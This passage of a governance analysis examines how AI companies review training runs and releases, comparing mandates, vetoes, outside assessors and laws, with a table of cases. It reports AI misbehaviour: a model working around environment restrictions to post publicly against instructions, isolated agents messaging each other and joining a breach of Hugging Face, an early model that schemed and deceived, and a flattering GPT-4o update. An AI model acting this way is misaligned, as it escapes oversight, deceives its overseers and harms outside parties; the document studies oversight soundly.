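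The writer of the dissent report plays devil's advocate, which worked less well in experiments than sincere disagreement. A written report may work better than an assigned speaker because the team can't ignore it as easily. Much will depend on who chooses the writer. An engineer who will need the training team's help next month has a reason to find only minor problems. Someone who already doubted the run would be closer to the sincere dissenters in those experiments.

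The vetoes create what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, but these leaders will all start from the same safety case, so their judgments may not be very independent. A veto would also delay research that at least two of them lead. The head of safety may not be much further removed from that work, since OpenAI merged safety back into research in July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

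OpenAI also intends to include safety in performance reviews. The senior leader in charge of a training run is directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This should make the people who propose a run more careful, because a missed harm would count against them personally. It could also tempt them to play incidents down, much as the Argentine loan officers gave flattering ratings to accounts they had managed badly. Other guidelines should make that harder, since OpenAI is to keep tamper-proof records of what its models do in training, and employees can request the original transcripts during an investigation.

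Training can also stop without a veto. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Acknowledging an alert takes seconds and doesn't resolve it, so the automatic pause mainly helps when nobody is watching, such as overnight. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

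When OpenAI published these rules, it described them as initial guidelines that it expected to change, and it was still putting them into practice.

### Reviews between training and release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards need to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the advisory group sometimes checks them. Checking only "sometimes" is a weak duty that leaves open which decisions the group will see.

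When OpenAI's staff start using a model, it leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and employees' Slack messages. With this access, it could do serious damage even if the public never used it, a risk that a release board could easily overlook. OpenAI therefore reviews the model before staff use it, testing whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

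OpenAI has also built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works even if the researchers didn't put a stop function in their own programs. This makes a halt easier to enforce, because the reviewers don't have to rely on the project team to carry it out.

### Who gathers the evidence

Reviewers who read reports depend on the people who write them. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. TNW relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and told TNW that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people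 are responsible for different risks.

This arrangement could improve detection. Specialists who work beside a model's developers learn things that a central team might never hear. TNW also points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But the specialists may share the developers' deadlines, and specialists in separate fields could each miss a danger that combines the two, such as a model that hacks a laboratory to obtain a pathogen. The advisory group's formal powers did not change, so reading its mandate alone would not reveal any effect of the reorganisation.

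Outside assessors are another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. OpenAI described the programme as a way to give people a clearer view of how companies assess and manage risks. On that description, the assessors provide information but do not decide on releases.

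In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If any other employee contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

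An assessor who can interview only approved people is less likely to meet someone who thinks the safety case is wrong, though some limits are reasonable for a company with secrets to protect. OpenAI also chose its own assessors and sets the terms of their access, so the programme lacks the independent appointment that was part of the Gujarat reform.

Employees may also be unsure what they can tell outsiders. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that abrupt dismissals leave colleagues guessing what is allowed, and that safety work needs clear procedures for working with outside experts. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever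 is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell assessors less.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's policy specifies which two executives normally decide on a release. Other companies have described their decision-makers in less detail. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. That body had a gatekeeping mandate, but outsiders can learn little from that phrase about how independent it is. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

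Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, sets a broader test for release. Those who recommend a release must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates then decide. Weighing benefits is sensible in principle, since a reviewer who ignored them would have no reason to approve anything. But the officers answer to the company, which receives much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk.

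In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta committed not to release a model whose risk remained high, and to stop developing one whose risk was critical. The review covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta left the judgment to senior decision-makers.

| Review | Question | Who makes the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases (April 2025) | Do the safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm? | Staff, in two reports | Chief executive or designee, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse |
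| OpenAI, training runs (September 2026) | Is the safety case sound? | Training team, answering a dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Should the company go ahead, given the risk report? | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and trust must approve |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Is the safety case adequate for each dangerous capability? | The company, in a safety case | A corporate governance body |
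| Microsoft (February 2025) | Is the risk low or medium, and do the benefits outweigh it? | Those recommending release | Executive officers or delegates |
| Meta (February 2025) | Is the remaining risk moderate at most? | Staff, with outside experts | Senior decision-makers |

Most of Meta's reviews concern ordinary changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Human assessors previously had to approve a change before it reached users. In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

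Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, people would still review new or complex issues, and it audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, though, it was considering automation in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. Automating routine cases could give human reviewers more time for difficult ones. But the people who want approval supply the answers, as they did in the bank rating system that loan officers manipulated. A team may also fail to recognise a new danger and describe it as routine.

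### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves, and what internal governance ensures that they do so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

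The Californian law does not require a review committee, a veto or any degree of independence. A company could probably comply by leaving the whole decision to its chief executive, if it published this arrangement and followed it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

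The code is more specific than the Californian law about who should oversee these risks. A company can meet the code's requirements on responsibility by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and by having an executive outside research and product development monitor its risk management. It should also discourage excessive risk-taking, for example by rewarding caution. OpenAI could comply and still give its research leaders vetoes over training, as long as someone else does the monitoring. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary are responsible for oversight for the EU, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether they could stop a release the parent company wanted.

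### What is binding and what remains private

SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. OpenAI's framework under the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mentions the release procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* only as a source of "additional detail", so it is unclear whether ignoring that procedure would break the law. The dissent report and the training vetoes came four months later, in guidelines that OpenAI has not presented as part of its legal framework, so for now it is safer to treat them as voluntary promises. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release has a firmer basis, because OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general.

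OpenAI may amend even its binding legal framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year.

Outsiders know least about how reviewers use their powers. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases, but it doesn't commit to publishing the advisory group's recommendation, so the public may not learn that leadership overruled the group. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires the company to publish how many releases the group opposed or how many of those went ahead anyway. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether leadership respects the group's advice or the group has learned to recommend what leadership already wants.

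## What AI company reviews have stopped and missed

AI companies seldom publish their reviewers' decisions. Most of what outsiders know comes from a lawsuit, company posts and former employees, and they learned of the most serious failure because its victim announced it. A review may fail because of its scope (the proposal never reached the reviewers), its detection ability (they did not notice the danger), its threshold (they noticed the danger and accepted it) or its power (they could not stop the proposal, or somebody bypassed them).

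### Releases that companies held back

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its power is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave on 12 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, report that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

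Kolter was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that his committee works. The public doesn't know which models it delayed, or why. Since management seems to have agreed each time, the testimony can't show whether the committee would win a dispute. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw such a model later. That is a good reason to set a lower threshold for delaying one. It is unclear whether this was one of Kolter's two delays.

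OpenAI also paused some training and testing in August 2026, when its Astra model approached Critical capability in cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for then improvising the safeguards, because it had never updated its framework to set any for models at that level. So reviewers had a rule for when to stop but no written standard for resuming. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

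A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press doesn't report who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it.

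The researchers seem to have detected a problem, and OpenAI acted on it before release. But the company was under unusual pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A bad release would have been especially embarrassing that week, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

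Outside reviewers have also opposed a release. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against using it inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic kept working on the model, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version that May. Apollo could only advise, but Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model, which made it harder to ignore.

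Some delays result from government intervention rather than internal review. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline under an emergency export-control directive. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anyone who counted delays from release dates alone would wrongly credit company reviewers with these decisions.

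### Reviews that people allegedly bypassed

Former OpenAI directors and executives have accused Sam Altman of misinforming them about safety reviews. In winter 2022, he told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

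Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and according to the same summary, Altman did not tell the board. One independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports that Toner has also said the board learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch.

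At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

Altman denies being dishonest. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Piedmont Exedra reported that when Musk's lawyer asked him about former colleagues' assessments, he said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. These replies concern his honesty in general rather than the GPT-4 approvals.

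OpenAI answered Toner in 2024 by citing an independent review, which found that the board had not fired Altman over product safety or security, according to Fortune (2024). That finding concerns the directors' reasons for firing him in November 2023, so it does not establish whether the committee had approved one enhancement or all three.

Toner and Murati describe similar conduct, which makes each account more believable. But they were not fully independent witnesses, because they and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had begun documenting Altman's actions together before the board fired him. Toner had also voted to remove him, and Murati now runs another AI company.

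If their accounts are right, the main fault was that the joint committee had too little power. It could refuse a feature, but that made little difference if the board believed the committee had approved it. Nobody has reported harm from the GPT-4 enhancements, and the committee might have approved the other two if it had considered them.

Harmless exceptions can still matter. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, said at the trial, while discussing the company's deployment safety board, that one model posed no huge risk but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Her worry resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

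Musk's own AI company, xAI, has admitted to a clearer bypass of review. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and got around its review of such changes. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. The review evidently depended on people choosing to submit their changes.

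### Warnings without a number, and tests that were too short

Reviewers sometimes notice a problem that they can't measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the following week that the model had done well in automated tests and that users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it and called the release the wrong decision.

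The expert testers had detected something, so the fault lay mainly in the threshold for acting on it. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they could not quantify their concern. The decision-makers gave more weight to users' approval, a poor measure here because people tend to like flattery. Prendergast's work on consumer feedback predicts this problem.

OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the numbers looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. This changed the mandate by lowering the burden of proof on people who object. The decision 17 months later to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but one case can't show that the promise caused it.

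Testers miss other failures. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing tests had not caught.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The task's instructions called for a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions, so tests built around short tasks and less persistent models had not exposed the problem.

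OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. Because the user wants the task finished, they may be inclined to dismiss the alert.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all those they missed to be minor. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so they may do worse on new kinds of failure. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in several weeks of use.

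The fault here was in detection. The small trial limited the damage but did not prevent all of it. OpenAI quickly closed the public post on GitHub, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries to the same contest. That did no obvious harm, but a leaked secret would have been just as hard to take back.

Reviewers can also approve rules that are plainly dangerous. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them. Reading the rules was enough to find this problem, without any technical test. Either the reviewers accepted the passages or they did not read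 them closely, just as the chair of Coast IRB did not read the fake device protocol.

### The breach that began in testing

OpenAI's most serious known failure, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, happened before any release review. The company disclosed it on 21 July. Not For Private Gain has pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, using the company's reports, outside investigations and press coverage.

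The first signs came in May, when a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The team did not understand what the messages meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

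About 700 agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the breach and reported it to the police.

The advice of 27 June put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop the test, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger would fail. If the responders had needed evidence that it was safe to continue, they would probably have paused the test, because nobody could yet explain what the agents were doing. OpenAI's August rule on alarms reverses that burden, but it works only if something raises an alarm. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

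Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable, and it quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Hindsight may make this argument look stronger than it was. If OpenAI's staff saw strange but harmless behaviour every week, the messages in May would not have stood out. By 7 July, however, they had a specific link between the evaluation and suspicious activity, and a server had crashed. A pause then would have meant losing a few days of testing, and what staff already knew was enough to justify it.

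The Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had heard about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company the committee oversees. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board.

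Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems, after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not sealed off. Anthropic published an account of three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's breach as arguably the most serious in scale, sophistication and effect.

### Three dismissals and the cost of objecting

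On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI had told Korbak the problem was the manner of communication with METR, which later became one of the company's embedded assessors. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job.

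Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher with good motives can still break a reasonable rule. But in their letter to OpenAI's review bodies, the three also raised a wider concern that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody has measured such an effect. If it exists, it would matter a lot, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only eleven days earlier after researchers spoke up. If fewer researchers speak up next time, the reviewers will detect fewer problems, even though their mandate has not changed.

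### Why nobody can calculate a rejection rate or a miss rate

The table lists the cases by date. The last column gives the most likely fault, which is often a matter of judgment.

| Date | Case | Who decided | Outcome | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT launch | OpenAI's management | Released; board reportedly not told | Power |
| Winter 2022 | Three GPT-4 enhancements | Joint committee with Microsoft | Allegedly only one approved | Power |
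| Before November 2023 | GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft | Reportedly went ahead without approval | Power |
| Undated | Model in Murati's testimony | Altman, according to Murati | False claim of an exemption, according to Murati | Power |
| Early 2025 | Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, with advice from Apollo | Not released in that form | None apparent |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Released, then withdrawn | Threshold |
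| May 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Somebody without authorisation | Review bypassed | Power |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI | Delayed | None apparent |
| August 2025 (revealed) | Meta's chatbot rules | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Approved, then changed | Threshold or detection |
| By May 2026 | Two unnamed models | Safety and Security Committee | Delayed | None known |
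| First half of 2026 | Long-running model | OpenAI | Staff access paused, then restored | Detection |
| May–July 2026 | Tests before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's staff | Continued | Scope, detection and threshold |
| August 2026 | Astra training and testing | OpenAI | Partly paused, then resumed | No standard for resuming |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Held back | None apparent |

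Calculating a rejection rate requires knowing how many proposals the reviewers considered. The two formal delays by Kolter's committee would be 10% of its final reviews if it completed 20, but 2.5% if it completed 80. OpenAI has published neither the number of reviews nor the number of less formal delays. A delay is also closer to an ethics board's request for changes than to a rejection.

The miss rate is even harder to measure. It is the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approved, so calculating it requires knowing which of the blocked models would have caused harm. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might have done serious damage or only caused a few customers minor annoyance.

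People also disagree about what counts as a miss. *Not For Private Gain* notes that some critics think OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether it did is a legal question, and a violation would not show that the model hurt anyone. The cases are also too different to combine into one total, since they include model releases, a change to one chatbot's instructions and a set of written rules.

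Which cases became public depended largely on luck. Outsiders know about the committee's two delays because Musk sued OpenAI, and they might never have heard of the Hugging Face breach if the victim had not disclosed it. Neither the lawsuit nor the disclosure had anything to do with how well other companies' reviewers were working.

Eleven of the 14 cases involve OpenAI. Its reviews may be worse than other companies', but it has also been through a public trial and published long accounts of its own failures. How many failures outsiders hear about depends on how many occur, what share the company notices and what share of those it publishes.

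Suppose one company has 20 failures in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes 90% of those. Outsiders learn of about 14. Another company has 60 failures, notices 30% and publishes 20% of those, so outsiders learn of about four. The second company has three times as many failures but looks much safer.

The table could easily mislead in this way about xAI, which appears only once. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness against OpenAI, yet she conceded under questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Google's absence from the table is not evidence that its reviewers miss less. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

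Companies may also choose which stops to announce. OpenAI had a reason to publicise the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, because Altman was calling for the industry to slow down. By contrast, Kolter described his committee's two delays only when he testified. The public record could therefore contain too many successes or too few relative to failures.

This bias also gives companies a reason to look less carefully or publish less, if customers, journalists and regulators judge them by the number of failures they admit. The Argentine loan officers, who faced a similar choice, reported bad news more honestly once they expected a successor to find it anyway. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee had delayed models or required other safeguards. If only OpenAI published those figures, it would probably look worse than competitors that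 published nothing.

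## Choosing a mandate for reviewing frontier AI models

Nobody has compared two mandates at an AI company, so a company setting up a review body has to rely mostly on evidence from banks, regulators and launch panels. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the main options and concludes that no single design suits every company. Some of the evidence from other fields applies to AI companies better than the rest, so it makes sense to consider each choice separately.

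### What the body reviews

Reviewing only releases is the narrowest option and costs the least, but it would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists reasons why tests of the finished model come too late. A model with aims its developers did not intend could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which tests of the model alone don't measure. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

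Reviewing how staff use AI models is feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the AI agents working inside each company.

The main argument against a wide scope is workload, since reviewers with too many files end up approving what they haven't read. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest doing most of the work before training ends. Staff can work out beforehand how a model might cause harm, how much risk is tolerable and which safeguards it will probably need. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers are left for after training, when everyone is waiting. The case for a wide scope rests on an incident at an AI company, so it depends little on evidence from other fields.

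### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has measured the danger, as with Challenger's O-rings in cold weather. The dangers of new AI models are often unmeasured too, so the argument for putting the burden on the project team applies fairly well to them.

Deciding what counts as proof is harder. A confident team can always meet a vague standard. If no team could meet the standard, the body would have to block everything, and in practice it would probably start accepting paperwork instead. Campos and colleagues want companies to set a tolerable level of risk in advance, as American aviation rules do by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Their illustrative limit for AI is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company would then choose a measurable sign of danger, such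 as success on certain hacking tasks, and decide how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. If the safeguards fell short, development would stop until they worked well enough.

Aviation has decades of data on failing parts, whereas the AI figures would come largely from expert judgment. People can also manipulate a number, as loan officers did when they re-entered data until a loan passed. Even so, a standard set before the results arrive is harder to relax afterwards. Campos and colleagues warn that without one, risk can keep rising as models become more capable, much as NASA came to accept more and more O-ring damage.

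### Advice or a veto

According to Schuett and colleagues, a company that wants to be legally bound by a board's decisions needs an outside board and a contract. They doubt that an internal board's decisions can be legally binding, because management can disband it. Even with a contract, the worst a company would legally face for ignoring the board is having to pay for the breach. The only binding ethics board they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

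Advisers can still publish their objections or resign. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members then resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board.

A subtler argument against a veto is that it changes who gets the job. Leaders may look for someone unlikely to stop a launch if the job comes with the power to do so, but they might accept a much sharper critic as an adviser without that power. The realistic choice is then between a sharp adviser and a compliant reviewer with a veto.

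Suppose an adviser and a veto holder each review the same ten dangerous proposals. The adviser spots eight and persuades management to stop three quarters of those, so she prevents six. The veto holder spots four and stops all four. The adviser prevents more as long as she persuades management more than half the time.

But her success rate probably won't stay the same from case to case. Management will resist hardest when a delay is most expensive, and the most valuable models may well be the most dangerous. If she wins only a quarter of those arguments, she stops two dangerous releases in ten, and the veto holder's four looks better. (Someone chosen for being agreeable might not use the veto under that pressure either, so even four may be generous.)

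More fundamentally, the argument assumes that the same leaders appoint both advisers and reviewers with a veto. Leaders who dislike criticism can choose compliant advisers too, and OpenAI's leadership already appoints its advisory group. If directors or outsiders choose the members instead, management has less opportunity to give the veto to someone weak. A company could also let sharp internal critics report directly to a board committee that can halt a release, so that nobody has to both criticize a release and decide whether to halt it.

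Nobody seems to have measured how a veto affects who gets appointed as a reviewer, so both the argument and the reply are guesses about behaviour. Still, they suggest settling who appoints the reviewers before giving them power. One compromise is to let reviewers delay a release for a fixed period. A mistaken objection would then do less harm, and leaders would have less reason to want a compliant reviewer.

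### One panel or opposed roles

A single neutral panel is quick and probably good enough for small updates. For a new model, the theory of advocates supports separate roles, and the experiments on bias suggest that anyone who prepared a case should not help decide on it. The team would write the safety case, someone who already doubts it would write the objections, and people who had done neither would decide. OpenAI's rules for training runs provide for a dissent report, but some of the leaders who decide also run the research.

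This evidence applies only moderately well to AI companies, because the experiments were short and they have few experts to choose from. The critic and the author of the safety case may be friends, or may want the same promotion.

The voting rule also needs care. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can become biased towards inaction if it needs a very large majority or too many members present to act. Under a gatekeeping mandate, inaction holds the model back, but if the company may release unless the board objects, the same rule makes it very hard for the board to object.

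### Appointment, pay and dismissal

Schuett and colleagues would let a board choose its own future members, and would allow members to be removed only for serious reasons, never for how they decided a case. They also warn that a company that funds a board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta funds its Oversight Board indirectly, by paying into a trust several years in advance.

The auditor experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence that how auditors are appointed and paid matters, at least when their work is also checked, although AI risks are harder to check than pollution. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar system for outside evaluators. A government agency would rate them and could assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high, and a common industry fund could pay them. The aim is to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company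 looks for the least demanding evaluator.

A draft bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress was looser on this point. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but evaluators can still hope to be hired again. Internal reviewers who own company shares have a similar problem, because their income is still tied to a successful launch even if their salary is fixed.

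Protection from dismissal has become a practical question since OpenAI dismissed three researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary (Koch et al., 2026), reports the account of one of them, Mikita Balesni. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. A rule that only a committee of directors may dismiss a reviewer would not prevent such disputes, but it would take the decision away from the managers whose projects the reviewer judges.

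Independent directors also need their own staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became formally more independent when Altman left it in 2024. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode said he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

### When time runs out

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule is weakest when the evaluator is overloaded. She suggests a limited extension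 of the deadline instead.

A company has to make the same choice for its own reviewers. Evidence from drug and patent reviews suggests that time pressure leads to worse approvals, although the size of the effect at the FDA is disputed. The finding probably applies to AI reviews too, since reviewers everywhere get tired and dread meetings about delays. The opposite default, holding a model until the reviewers finish, also has a drawback, because they can avoid blame by never finishing.

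An extension with an end date puts some pressure on both sides, because the team can't win by waiting and the reviewers eventually have to explain to the directors why they have no answer. A six-week review would take up nearly 40% of the gap between major model releases, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts at roughly 110 days.

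### Overriding the reviewers

Somebody will need the power to overrule a review body that is plainly wrong. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could do so by the same voting majority that the reviewers needed. A written record should show who overruled whom, why, and what they expected to happen, so that someone can check the prediction a year later. Little direct evidence supports this. The closest is the finding that Argentine loan officers were more candid before a handover.

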